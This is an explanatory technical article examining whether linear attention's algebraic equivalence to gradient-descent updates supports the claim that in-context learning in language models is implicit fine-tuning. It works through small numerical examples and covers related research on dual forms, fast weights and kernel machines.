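# Linear attention as gradient descent, and in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning

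## Attention, gradient steps and learning from examples in a prompt

In-context learning is when a language model gets better at a task by using examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. The weights are the numbers, learned during training, that determine how the model predicts what comes next in a text. Fine-tuning, the older way to teach a trained model a new task, changes the weights by continuing the training on examples of the task. It usually uses some form of gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error.

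Language models use an operation called attention to carry information from one part of a text to another. Linear attention, which is attention without a normalizing step, computes the same output as a plain layer of weights plus a certain sum of simple matrices. Gradient descent changes such a layer by adding a sum of the same form. On this basis, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that a language model with examples in its prompt is in effect fine-tuning itself on them. The algebra is short and undisputed, but it is far less clear how much of this much larger claim it supports. Judging that requires a fairly exact idea of what attention computes and what a gradient step is.

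### One task, taught in two ways

Suppose the task is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. With the template that Dai and colleagues used, a prompt might run:

> Sentence: A warm and funny film. Sentiment: positive. Sentence: Two hours I will not get back. Sentiment: negative. Sentence: The cast is wonderful. Sentiment:

The first two sentences with their labels are the demonstrations. The last sentence is the test input, whose label the model must predict. (Many papers call it the "query", which is easy to confuse with the query vectors of attention, described below.) Nothing in the prompt states the task. The model continues the text, and it classifies the sentence as positive if "positive" is a more probable continuation than "negative".

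Demonstrations can greatly improve a model's accuracy. The smaller of the two models that Dai and colleagues studied, which has 1.3 billion weights, scored 70.5% on a standard set of film-review sentences with no demonstrations and 92.7% with at most 32. The second figure is something of a best case, because the researchers tried different random draws of demonstrations and kept the one that scored highest on the same validation data.

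*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "in-context learning" along with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Brown and colleagues typically gave the model between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as its window of 2,048 tokens could hold. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognizes one that it met in training. Recognition is plausible when the task is to judge film reviews, because any large body of text contains plenty of praise and blame. It is a much poorer explanation when the labels are arbitrary. If the demonstrations pair favourable reviews with one unrelated word and unfavourable reviews with another, the model cannot have memorized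 the pairing, so it has to learn it within a single forward pass, that is, one run of the computation from input to output. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines this case in three models of 3 to 4 billion weights.

Fine-tuning on the same two reviews would instead change the model's weights. One would feed the model the first review, measure how low a probability it assigned to the label "positive", compute the gradient of that error and adjust the weights, then do the same with the second review and its label. The prompt would then contain only the test input. The demonstrations would affect the output only through the changed weights, which would also affect how the model processes every later text. Brown and colleagues described fine-tuning as typically using thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

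In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open models the same strings from artificial grammars, up to 1,024 at a time, either as training data or as a prompt. They then tested whether each model rated grammatical strings as more probable than ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the same language, and the two did equally well on different languages. The two methods led models to assign similar probabilities to strings when the language was only partly learned, but these probabilities diverged as proficiency rose. A model may therefore learn different things from the same examples depending on the method. These results describe behaviour, whereas the algebraic argument is about how the outputs are computed, and two procedures can produce the same outputs through unrelated computations.

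### From tokens to keys, values and queries

Nearly all the work on this subject concerns the transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer operates on tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. It then passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

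Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, wrote out the steps in pseudocode. In a model of the GPT kind, each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, followed by a feed-forward block, which works on every position separately. Neither block replaces the vector at a position. Each computes an output from it and adds that output to it:

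x ← x + Attention(x), then x ← x + FeedForward(x)

These additions are the residual connections. Because of them, each layer adds a correction to a running total, which is one reason people have compared a stack of layers to a series of learning steps. The two formulas omit layer normalization, which rescales the vector to a standard mean and variance before each block.

Inside the attention block, three matrices that training has fixed turn the vector x at each position into three others:

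q = W_Q x,  k = W_K x,  v = W_V x

They are the query, the key and the value. All vectors are columns, and a raised T marks the transpose, so that kᵀq is the dot product of k and q. To compute the output at one position, say the last token of the film-review prompt, attention takes the query of that position, compares it with the key of every position available to it, and uses the results to weight the corresponding values. Let K be the matrix with the keys k₁, …, kₙ as its columns, V the matrix with the values v₁, …, vₙ as its columns, and d the number of entries in a key. Softmax attention is then

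V softmax(Kᵀq / √d)

Here Kᵀq is a list of n scores, one for each position. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so position i receives the weight

exp(kᵢᵀq / √d) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼᵀq / √d)

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that if the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. In their own model d was 64, so a typical score would have magnitude about 8 before the division and about 1 after it. They suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would hamper training.

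A model that predicts the next token must not draw on later tokens, so a causal mask limits the query at position t to the keys and values of positions 1 to t. In softmax attention, the mask sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In the example, the second review can draw on the first but not vice versa, and the test input can draw on both. The formulas describe one attention head, but real transformers run several in parallel in each layer, each with its own W_Q, W_K and W_V.

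### Linear attention

Remove the softmax, and with it the constant √d, and the formula shrinks to

V Kᵀ q = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀq)

Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) call this operation unnormalized dot attention in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, but it is more commonly called linear attention. The weight of each value is just the dot product of its key with the query. The weights can be negative and need not add up to any fixed total. Doubling every key doubles the output, whereas softmax attention would still return a weighted average of the values.

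Linear attention is convenient for theory because it can multiply V by Kᵀ before multiplying by the query. The product is a single matrix whose size does not depend on the length of the prompt, and it acts on the query as any layer of weights would. Softmax attention has to compute Kᵀq before it uses the values, because softmax acts on all the scores together.

Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, observe that without softmax, a store of keys and values that grows with the text can do no more than one matrix of fixed size. Softmax allows sharp discrimination among many stored items, and in practice the original linear transformers performed well below softmax transformers. Although the two architectures are closely related, extending an exact result about linear attention to the standard transformer therefore requires a separate argument.

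### Outer products and the gradient of a linear layer

The outer product of two column vectors a and b is the matrix a bᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is aᵢbⱼ. For a = (1, 2, 3) and b = (4, 5), it has three rows: (4, 5), (8, 10) and (12, 15). In any outer product, every row is a multiple of b and every column is a multiple of a, so the matrix has rank one (or zero, if a or b is zero). The matrix in the example has six entries, but the five entries of a and b are enough to specify it. If a and b each had 1,000 entries, 2,000 numbers would specify a matrix with a million entries.

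Gradients of linear layers have this shape. A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give an output z = W x. Let L be the loss on one example, which can be any differentiable measure of error that depends on W only through z. Let g be the output gradient ∂L/∂z, whose entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as zᵢ rises. To find the gradient with respect to W, we need the rate at which the loss rises with each weight Wᵢⱼ.

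The weight Wᵢⱼ sits in row i, and row i enters only one output, zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ. A change in Wᵢⱼ therefore leaves all the other outputs alone and moves zᵢ at the rate xⱼ. By the chain rule the loss then changes at the rate

∂L/∂Wᵢⱼ = gᵢ xⱼ

That is the entry in row i and column j of an outer product, so for the matrix as a whole

∂L/∂W = g xᵀ

For one example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the output gradient g times the transpose of the input x. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021) gives a short proof, and Alasmary (2026), in *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm*, works through the same result entry by entry for a small network. In a network of many layers, the forward pass computes x, which depends only on earlier layers. Backpropagation computes g by working back from the loss towards the input, so g depends on later layers as well.

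The derivation doesn't specify the loss, which affects only g and not the other factor, x. For the squared error ½‖z − y‖², where y is the target, g is z − y. For the usual loss of a language model, the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) gives the entries of g at the final output. Each entry is a token's predicted probability, minus one if that token is correct.

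Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient, η being the learning rate. It is convenient to fold the minus sign and the learning rate into one vector, the error signal e = −η g, as Irie and colleagues do. A step on one example then adds e xᵀ to the weights. With the squared error, e is η(y − z), which points from the current output towards the target. For a step on n examples at once the gradients add up, and the change in the weights is

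ΔW = Σᵢ eᵢ xᵢᵀ

Katz and colleagues apply the same formula to a single text of n tokens. Each token contributes one outer product, so they conclude that the gradient of a weight matrix has rank at most n. In plain gradient descent, the change to the matrix is a scaled sum of these outer products. Adam, which Phuong and Hutter describe as the method most often used in practice, rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so the change is generally no longer such a sum.

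### The question

The product V Kᵀ in linear attention is also a sum of outer products, Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ, with one term for each position. The terms for the demonstration positions are what the demonstrations add to the linear map that acts on the query. The keys correspond to the layer's inputs in ΔW, and the values correspond to the error signals.

But an error signal is, by definition, derived from a loss. A value vector is W_V x, where W_V is a fixed matrix and x is the output of the earlier layers at that position. For the value of the token "positive" after the first film review to be an error signal in the ordinary sense, it would have to encode something like the difference between that label and the model's own prediction for the review. The formula doesn't subtract a prediction from a target, although training might have shaped the weights so that the value vector encodes such a difference.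 The form of the sum also proves little by itself, since every matrix can be written as a sum of outer products.

When attention to demonstrations adds a matrix to a linear map, that matrix could be a gradient step in three senses. It might only have the form of a gradient step. It might be a true step on some loss, though perhaps not one that anybody would choose to minimize. Or it might be close to the step that fine-tuning on the same demonstrations would take. Most readers will take "implicit fine-tuning" to mean this third sense, which is by far the hardest to establish.

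## The identity between linear attention and a trained linear layer

Gradient descent and linear attention both produce sums of outer products, so moving a pair of brackets turns one into the other. The proof is equally short in both directions, but the conclusions are not equally strong. A linear layer trained by gradient descent is always an attention operation over its training examples. Linear attention can also be rewritten as a layer with a weight matrix, but the algebra does not guarantee that this matrix is a gradient.

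### From a trained layer to attention

Suppose a linear layer starts with the weights W₀, and plain gradient descent then trains it on the inputs x₁, …, xₙ, with the error signals e₁, …, eₙ. The layer ends up with

W = W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢ xᵢᵀ

For a new input x, its output is

W x = W₀ x + Σᵢ (eᵢ xᵢᵀ) x = W₀ x + Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢᵀ x)

The second step uses the associativity of matrix multiplication. Applying the matrix eᵢ xᵢᵀ to x gives the same result as scaling eᵢ by the dot product xᵢᵀ x. The sum on the right is linear attention, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as the keys and the error signals as the values. This is Corollary 1 of Irie and colleagues, who call W x the primal form of the layer and the expression with the sum its dual form.

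The corollary covers an entire training run. Each error signal is computed with the layer's weights at that training step, so later error signals depend on earlier ones. An example used ten times in training appears ten times in the sum. In a deep network, every linear layer has its own dual form, whose keys are the inputs that reached that layer during training. Irie and colleagues contrast this identity, which is exact for each layer, with a similar result by Domingos (2020) that covers an entire network but holds only approximately.

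A layer with two inputs and one output is small enough to check by hand. Its weights start at zero, and it is trained with the squared error and a learning rate of 1. The first training input is (1, 0), with target 2. The layer outputs 0, so the error signal is 2 and the weights become (2, 0). The second training input is (1, 1), with target 1. The layer now outputs 2, which is too high by 1, so the error signal is −1 and the weights become (2, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). Given the new input (3, 1), the trained layer outputs 3 − 1 = 2.

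The dual form gives the same output without computing the weights. The dot products of (3, 1) with the two training inputs are 3 and 4, and the error signals are 2 and −1, so the output is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2.

### From attention to a matrix

Now start from attention, with arbitrary keys and values, and move the brackets back:

V Kᵀ q = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢᵀ q) = (Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ) q

The last bracket does not contain the query, so for every query, attending to the n stored pairs gives the same output as one linear layer with weights Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ. Irie and colleagues state this as Proposition 1, and the corollary about trained layers follows immediately.

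The same numbers can illustrate a prompt with two demonstrations, each reduced to a single key and value. The keys are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the values are 2 and −1. The test input supplies the query (3, 1). Attention computes 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. The matrix is 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (1, 1) = (1, −1), which has a single row because each value has one entry. Multiplying it by the query also gives 3 − 1 = 2.

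| Trained linear layer | Linear attention | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training inputs xᵢ | Keys kᵢ | (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
| Error signals eᵢ | Values vᵢ | 2 and −1 |
| New input x | Query q | (3, 1) |
| Change in weights, W − W₀ | V Kᵀ | (1, −1) |
| Change in output, (W − W₀) x | Attention output, V Kᵀ q | 2 |

The numbers in the two columns agree but have different origins. In the trained layer, −1 was the difference between a target and an output, whereas in the prompt it is just the second demonstration's value and involves no target. The matrix also doesn't determine a unique set of targets. The weights (1, −1) could result from the two training steps above, with targets 2 and 1, or from one step on both examples at once, starting from zero weights, with targets 2 and −1. In the second case, every output is 0, so the error signals equal the targets. The weights could also have been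 set by hand.

Corollary 1 can be stated in terms of gradients because it applies to a layer assumed to be trained by gradient descent, an assumption absent from Proposition 1. Dai and colleagues applied the derivation in this reverse direction to a language model's attention, and they regard the values of the demonstrations as meta-gradients only "by analogy" with the error signals.

### When the identity holds

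The identity requires the output to be linear in the query, or in a fixed function φ of the query. If φ is applied to the keys and the query before taking dot products, the output is linear in φ(q) and the matrix is Σᵢ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) chose a φ whose entries are all positive, which makes the attention weights positive. They also noted that the exponential inside softmax corresponds to a φ with infinitely many entries, so no finite matrix can reproduce it exactly.

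The keys and values must stay the same when the query changes. In a trained layer they do, because training ends before the new input arrives. In a prompt it depends on the architecture. With a causal mask, the demonstrations' keys and values don't depend on the test input, but the test input's own tokens add keys and values that do. Only the demonstrations' share of the sum is therefore a fixed matrix. Without the mask, even that share would change with the test input from the second layer on, because the first layer would already have mixed the test input into the demonstrations.

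The identity also requires unnormalized attention. Katharopoulos and colleagues' version divides the output by the sum of the scores, which also depends on the query, so no matrix can reproduce it. Doubling the query in the example doubles the scores from 3 and 4 to 6 and 8, and their sum doubles too, so the normalized output does not change. A matrix would double its output. Normalized attention can still avoid storing each key and value by keeping the vector Σᵢ φ(kᵢ) alongside the matrix and dividing by its dot product with φ(q), but the result is a ratio of two linear functions, not a linear layer.

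The identity requires the trained layer's updates to be sums of outer products. Adam doesn't preserve this form, but momentum and weight decay do, because they only rescale terms already in the sum (weight decay also shrinks W₀).

### What the matrix keeps and what it loses

Shuffling the stored pairs does not change the output, as long as each value stays with its key, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. This holds only for pairs already stored, since training in a different order can change the pairs themselves. If the layer in the example had been trained on its two examples in the opposite order, both error signals would have been 1, the weights would have ended at (2, 1), and the output for (3, 1) would have been 7 instead of 2. Irie and colleagues similarly note that the order of training affects the stored vectors. Likewise, moving a demonstration in a prompt can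 change its keys and values before attention adds them up.

If a query is orthogonal to every key, all its scores are zero and linear attention returns zero. A trained layer given such an input outputs W₀ x, the same as before training. In the example, the two keys span the whole plane, so no nonzero query is orthogonal to both. But if the prompt held only the first demonstration, with key (1, 0), attention would return zero for a query such as (0, 5), however large the demonstration's value. With two demonstrations and keys of 1,000 entries, there are at least 998 independent query directions in which the demonstrations have no effect.

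Overlap between keys also causes retrieval errors. Querying the example's store with its own first key, (1, 0), should return the first value, 2, but the scores are 1 and 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, pointed out that keys must be orthogonal to avoid this interference, and a space of d dimensions can hold only d orthogonal vectors. A sequence longer than d can therefore overfill the matrix. They replaced plain addition with the delta rule, which accounts for what the matrix already returns for a key before writing to it.

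Finally, many different stores give the same matrix. The pairs with keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 1 and −1 also produce (1, −1), and so does the single pair with key (1, −1) and value 1. Irie and colleagues mention that decomposing a trained weight matrix can give a more compact attention system than the one in their corollary, but the keys then lose their link to the training examples. The matrix therefore does not identify the demonstrations in a prompt, and two quite different prompts could have exactly the same effect on every later query in a given head.

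### The meaning of "dual"

The dual form of a linear layer is a second way to evaluate the same function. It agrees with the original form at every stage of training, whether or not the weights minimize anything. The term "dual" has a different meaning in optimization theory, where it refers to a maximization problem paired with a minimization problem (the primal). The best value of the dual problem is a lower bound on the best value of the primal, and under suitable conditions the two are equal.

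The two senses of "dual" are easy to confuse because support vector machines involve both. Training one of these classifiers means solving a dual optimization problem, and the solution gives the coefficients of the training examples in the classifier's dual form. The dual form of linear attention does not come from solving such a problem. When Dai and colleagues write that attention "has a dual form of gradient descent", they use "dual" in Irie and colleagues' sense, which does not imply an optimum.

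### What each form costs

If a key has d entries and a value has m, the matrix takes up d × m numbers regardless of how many pairs went into it, and applying it to a query takes d × m multiplications. A store of n pairs takes up n × (d + m) numbers, and reading it takes the same number of multiplications. If keys and values both have 64 entries, the two forms need equal storage and equal multiplications at 32 pairs. In the running example, the matrix is already smaller, with two numbers compared to six in the store.

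The dual form takes too much memory to be a practical way to run a network trained on a large amount of data. One of the small image classifiers that Irie and colleagues trained has a layer with 800 inputs and 800 outputs, or 640,000 weights. Its training produced 384,000 pairs, and storing them would take about 614 million numbers. The dual form also has to store W₀, which alone is as large as the trained matrix.

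Language models benefit from the identity in the opposite direction. Softmax attention compares each position with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the growing store with a running matrix, to which each new token adds one outer product:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + vₜ φ(kₜ)ᵀ

The total computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, and each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text already is. Their version also updates the running vector for the normalization. They reported generation up to 4,000 times faster than with softmax on very long sequences.

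For short sequences, storing the vectors can be the better choice. *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) describes its model with a matrix, but the simulations used stored vectors because the sequences had fewer steps than the vectors had entries. Storing vectors also allowed training on many sequences at once, which is awkward when each sequence has its own matrix. Current training methods can combine the two forms only because both give the same result. As Irie and Gershman describe, these methods split a sequence into chunks, use attention within each chunk, and use a matrix to carry over everything from earlier chunks.

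### An old result

The first version of the identity concerned the perceptron, a classifier Rosenblatt introduced in 1958. A perceptron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and assigns a class according to the sign. After each mistake in training, it adds the input to its weights or subtracts it, depending on the correct class. The trained weights are therefore a signed sum of the examples it got wrong, and its score for a new input is a signed sum of dot products with those examples. Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoèr (1964), in *Theoretical foundation of potential functions method in pattern recognition*, proved that this procedure is a case of their method, which builds a classifier by summing functions attached to the training examples. Their proofs that the method converges in finitely many steps therefore applied to the perceptron too. The same argument extends to a layer with many outputs,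 because each row of its weight matrix can be treated as a separate perceptron.

Storing pairs of patterns as a sum of outer products has a separate history, which Schlag and colleagues trace from work by Steinbuch in 1961 and Kohonen in 1972 to the networks that Hopfield described in 1982. In all of these, the designer fixed the rule for storing given patterns, and the network did not learn what to store.

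That came with fast weights, which change while a network processes a sequence, whereas slow weights stay fixed after ordinary training. The idea dates from the 1980s, but Schmidhuber (1991), in *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links*, trained a slow network by gradient descent to produce the weight changes of a fast one. He considered giving the slow network either one output for every weight of the fast network or one output for every unit at either end of the connections. In the second design, each weight changes by the product of the outputs for the two units it connects, which amounts to adding an outer product to the weight matrix. For a fast network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this reduces the number of outputs the slow network needs from a million to 2,000.

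The tasks in the 1991 paper were tiny. In one, the fast network had to switch on its output at the first event B after an event A, however long ago A had occurred. The system learned this within 300 time steps with one output per weight, and within 800 with outer products. In another, the network had to remember in which of three slots a driver had parked a car while irrelevant inputs kept arriving. For this task, the system used one output per weight and needed up to 6,000 steps.

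That system differed from linear attention in two ways. After each addition, it passed the fast weights through a squashing function that kept them between 0 and 1, so they were not a plain sum. The fast network also took the input directly instead of first projecting it into a query. Schlag and colleagues obtained linear attention by dropping the squashing function and adding the query projection, and the equivalence is exact for this modified system.

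Ba and colleagues had published much the same derivation five years earlier for a recurrent network, in which one hidden vector served as both key and value. In most of their experiments, they shrank the matrix by 5% at every step before adding the next outer product, so a vector stored ten steps before the newest one had about 60% of the newest one's weight. With this decay, the order of the sequence matters. The identity still holds, because the same derivation works once each value is multiplied by the decay accumulated since it was stored.

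Irie and Gershman say that all these derivations, from the recurrent network to the linear transformer, are the same as the one Aizerman and colleagues used for the perceptron. In 2022, Irie and colleagues wrote that none of their mathematical results was new. They restated the result for the weight matrices of deep networks, using the terms keys, values and queries familiar from transformers, and then used it to find which training examples a network relied on when it classified a new image.

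## Reading a trained network as attention over its training examples

In a layer trained by gradient descent, the values are error signals and the keys are the layer's training inputs, so for any test input we can list the training examples that contributed to the layer's output. Irie and colleagues did this for small networks, and their experiments give some idea of how much such a list explains.

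### Recording a training run

Irie and colleagues train the network as usual, but save the input to every linear layer for every example in every batch. They then run a test example through the trained network and take the dot product of each layer's input with every vector saved for that layer. These dot products are the attention weights. Computing the layer's output from them would also require the error signals, but the main analysis uses only the attention weights.

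Their image classifier has three linear layers. The first maps the pixels of a small greyscale image to 800 numbers, the second maps those to 800 more, and the third produces ten scores, one for each class. After each of the first two layers, the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. They trained the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, for 3,000 updates with 128 images each. This gave 384,000 stored pairs per layer and a test accuracy of 97%. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so each one is stored about six times.

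For one test image of a 6, many training images of a 6 received high weights in every layer. But some images of a 0 scored just as high or higher. One particular 0 often came up among the top three matches in different experiments, presumably because its strokes overlap with those of many other digits. Since single matches are a poor guide, the researchers added up the weights for each class. They then checked, over the whole test set, how often the class with the largest total matched the network's output or the true label:

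| Layer | Network right: total matches output | Network wrong: total matches output | Network wrong: total matches true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75.1% | 49.5% | 17.2% |
| Second | 78.8% | 52.9% | 18.0% |
| Third | 84.7% | 60.1% | 20.6% |

When the network was wrong, the totals matched its mistaken output far more often than the true label, which suggests that the weights track what the network is doing. In the first layer, however, the keys and the query are the raw images, so the weights would be the same if the network had learned nothing. The 75% therefore reflects how well overlapping pixels identify a digit, and only the rise to 85% can come from learning. Even the third layer's totals identify only about 83% of the digits correctly, compared with the network's 97%.

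### What the weights leave out

Each training example contributes its attention weight times its error signal, so the weight alone doesn't show how much the example matters. In the two-input layer from the previous section, the new input (3, 1) gives the two training examples weights of 3 and 4. Their error signals are 2 and −1, so their contributions are 6 and −4. The second example has the larger weight but the smaller effect, and it lowers the output. Irie and colleagues tried scaling each weight by the length of its error signal but saw no consistent trend, presumably because the length ignores the signs.

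Ignoring the signs matters less in the last layer. With the usual classification loss, a training image of a 6 has an error signal that is positive for class 6 and negative for every other class, and relu prevents the attention weights from being negative. A stored 6 can therefore only raise the score for class 6 or leave it unchanged. The size of the increase still depends on the error signal, which is close to zero if the network was already confident that the image was a 6, so such an image contributes almost nothing even when its attention weight is high. In the earlier layers, error signals have no fixed relation to the classes, so a large total attention weight on 6s may not push the network towards answering 6.

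In layers after the first, each stored key also depends on the network's weights at the training step when it was stored, so an image that appeared six times has six different keys. The query, however, comes from the finished network. A high attention weight therefore doesn't mean that the finished network represents two images similarly. Recomputing the keys with the finished network would make the comparison cleaner, but the sum would no longer equal the layer's output. Irie and colleagues found no clear tendency for the highest attention weights to fall on recent examples.

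### Forgetting when nothing is erased

One experiment used a second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, which has images of clothing in the same format. Both datasets have ten classes and shared the network's ten outputs, so output 3, for example, stood for both the digit 3 and a dress. A network trained on the two datasets together reached 97% accuracy on digits and 87% on clothing. Another network was trained on digits for 3,000 updates and then on clothing for 3,000 more. It reached 85% on clothing, but its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%.

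Yet the dual form still contains every pair from the first phase. Leaving the clothing pairs out of the sum in every layer would restore the original digit classifier exactly. In the two-input layer, leaving out the second pair gives 2 × 3 = 6, the output after the first training step alone. The network classifies digits poorly because their queries also match the clothing pairs. Irie and colleagues show a clearly written 1 that the network classified as a 3. In the first layer, training images of 1s and of dresses both received high attention weights, and by the third layer dresses had the largest total weight.

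On this account, forgetting is a failure of retrieval. But the account depends on a log of the training run, and the network contains only its weight matrices. Nobody can subtract the clothing pairs from those matrices without knowing what the pairs were. High attention weights across the two datasets are also not enough to explain the damage. In the jointly trained network, the top three matches for an ankle boot in the last layer also included digits, and that network still classified 97% of digits correctly.

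### Language models

Irie and colleagues also recorded the training of two small LSTM language models, which read text one token at a time and carry a state forward. One was trained to predict words in WikiText-2, which contains about two million words from Wikipedia. For a test sentence about a warship, beginning "Her principal role", the three training words with the highest weights at "principal" were "main", "secondary" and "primary", all preceded by "Her" and all from pages about other warships. A grammatically similar passage about the singer Nina Simone ("Her first hit song") was not among the top matches, which suggests that the subject mattered as well as the grammar.

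The other model learned Aesop's fables character by character. A passage about a wolf making off "as fast as his legs would carry him" matched one about a hare "running as fast as he could". These examples are intuitive but few, and the researchers found the Nina Simone passage by hand. They did not measure how often such matches occur or test whether removing the matched passages from the sum would change the prediction.

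Storage is a serious obstacle for large models. Irie and colleagues estimate that saving the inputs to a single self-attention layer of GPT-3 over its 300 billion training tokens would take 14 petabytes, and GPT-3 has 96 such layers. One could avoid storing the inputs by training the model twice, computing the test queries after the first run and their dot products with the training inputs during the second, but the second run would have to reproduce the first exactly. The method cannot analyse an already trained model without either a record of its training or a way to repeat it exactly. Training with Adam also breaks the identity, as noted earlier.

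The dual form still helps interpret the value vectors in a prompt. The matrix W_V that produces them is a trained linear layer, so it also has a dual form if plain gradient descent trained it. Irie and colleagues describe self-attention as two levels of retrieval, in which the projections first retrieve from the training data and softmax attention then retrieves from the results. A demonstration's value therefore contains error signals, but they come from errors the model made on its training text, so they don't make the value an error signal for the demonstration itself.

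### One kernel for a whole network

The dual form gives a separate list of weights for each layer, and these lists do not combine into one account of a prediction, because each layer's query depends on the layers before it. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, derived a single sum over training examples for the whole network. A kernel machine predicts with

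y = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

where the kernel K measures the similarity between the new input x and the training input xᵢ. Linear attention over training examples is the case where K is the dot product.

To see where the kernel comes from, consider a network with one output y(x), and let ∇y(x) be the gradient of that output with respect to all the weights. A gradient step with learning rate ε changes the weights by −ε Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇y(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i. If the step is small, the output for a new input x changes by approximately

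Δy(x) ≈ −ε Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

In the limit of infinitely small steps, adding up these changes over training gives the final output exactly. The kernel, which Domingos calls the path kernel, is the dot product of the two gradients, accumulated along the path the weights took. Two inputs count as similar if adjusting the weights to raise the output for one would also raise it for the other.

For a linear model, ∇y(x) is x whatever the weights are, so the approximation is exact for steps of any size and the path kernel reduces to the dot product. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the weights move, even within a single step, so the formula is only approximate in practice.

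Domingos concluded that a deep network's weights are effectively "a superposition of the training examples". He also argued that the result casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations, since the features it uses are the gradients of a predefined function. The second conclusion seems too strong. The gradients depend on the path the weights took during training, so nobody can write down the kernel beforehand. The coefficients aᵢ also depend on the test input, as he acknowledges, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed after training.

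Later work has relaxed some of the theorem's assumptions. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) extends it to learning rates that vary during training, but still assumes infinitely small steps. In *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023), Bell, Geyer and colleagues found that the theorem's formula is significantly inaccurate at the step sizes used in practice. They derived an exact formula by holding the training gradients fixed during each step and averaging the test input's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones.

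In general, this gives a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step. Bell and colleagues reduce the sum to a single kernel machine for classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, provided the untrained network gives the same output for every input. They ensured this by setting the last layer's initial weights to zero. Their calculation also requires a record of training, consisting of the network's weights at every step.

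### Keeping the pairs and changing the retrieval

If a trained layer is linear attention over its training examples, a stronger form of attention might make a better layer. Irie and colleagues suggested using softmax, and Irie returned to the idea with a group mainly at Google. In *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks*, Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues (2026) built networks whose layers store each pair instead of adding it into a matrix. Each training example adds a new pair to every one of these layers.

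Deciding which keys and values to store is the hard part. One alternative to the dot product is a radial basis function, which gives a key a higher score the closer it is to the query. Storing the layer's input as the key and the error signal as the value, as in the original method, still works for this function and amounts to gradient descent on a weight matrix with infinitely many columns.

The recipe fails with softmax because every new key adds to the denominator. Suppose the store holds only the first pair from the two-input layer, with key (1, 0) and value 2. Softmax attention then returns 2 for every query. Adding the key (1, 1) with value 0 would not change the output of linear attention, but it reduces the softmax output for the query (3, 1) from 2 to about 0.54. Even a tiny error signal can therefore change the output a lot. Schlegel and colleagues solved this by giving each pair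 its own weight, which multiplies its exponential in both the numerator and the denominator. A new pair can then have very little influence, and they used gradient descent to derive how large its weight should be.

They tested the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. After one pass through the 50,000 training images, the weighted softmax version reached 59.4% accuracy and the radial basis version 58.8%. Both beat conventional fully connected networks trained with any of the optimizers they tried. After 50 passes, both still beat conventional networks trained with plain gradient descent or Adam, but one trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, scored highest. Accuracy fell sharply when they replaced the exponential in a trained network with the linear approximation 1 + x, so the gains seem to depend on nonlinear retrieval.

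Storing the pairs takes a lot of memory. Fifty passes over the training data produce 2.5 million pairs, which take up 61.5 gigabytes for one layer with 3,072 inputs and outputs, compared with about 38 megabytes for an ordinary weight matrix. In preliminary tests, a hybrid version performed well with far fewer pairs by adding one only when an input was far enough from every stored key. Weight decay could also limit growth by shrinking old pairs until they are small enough to delete. The researchers suggest that keeping past activations might help with forgetting, but they did not test this.

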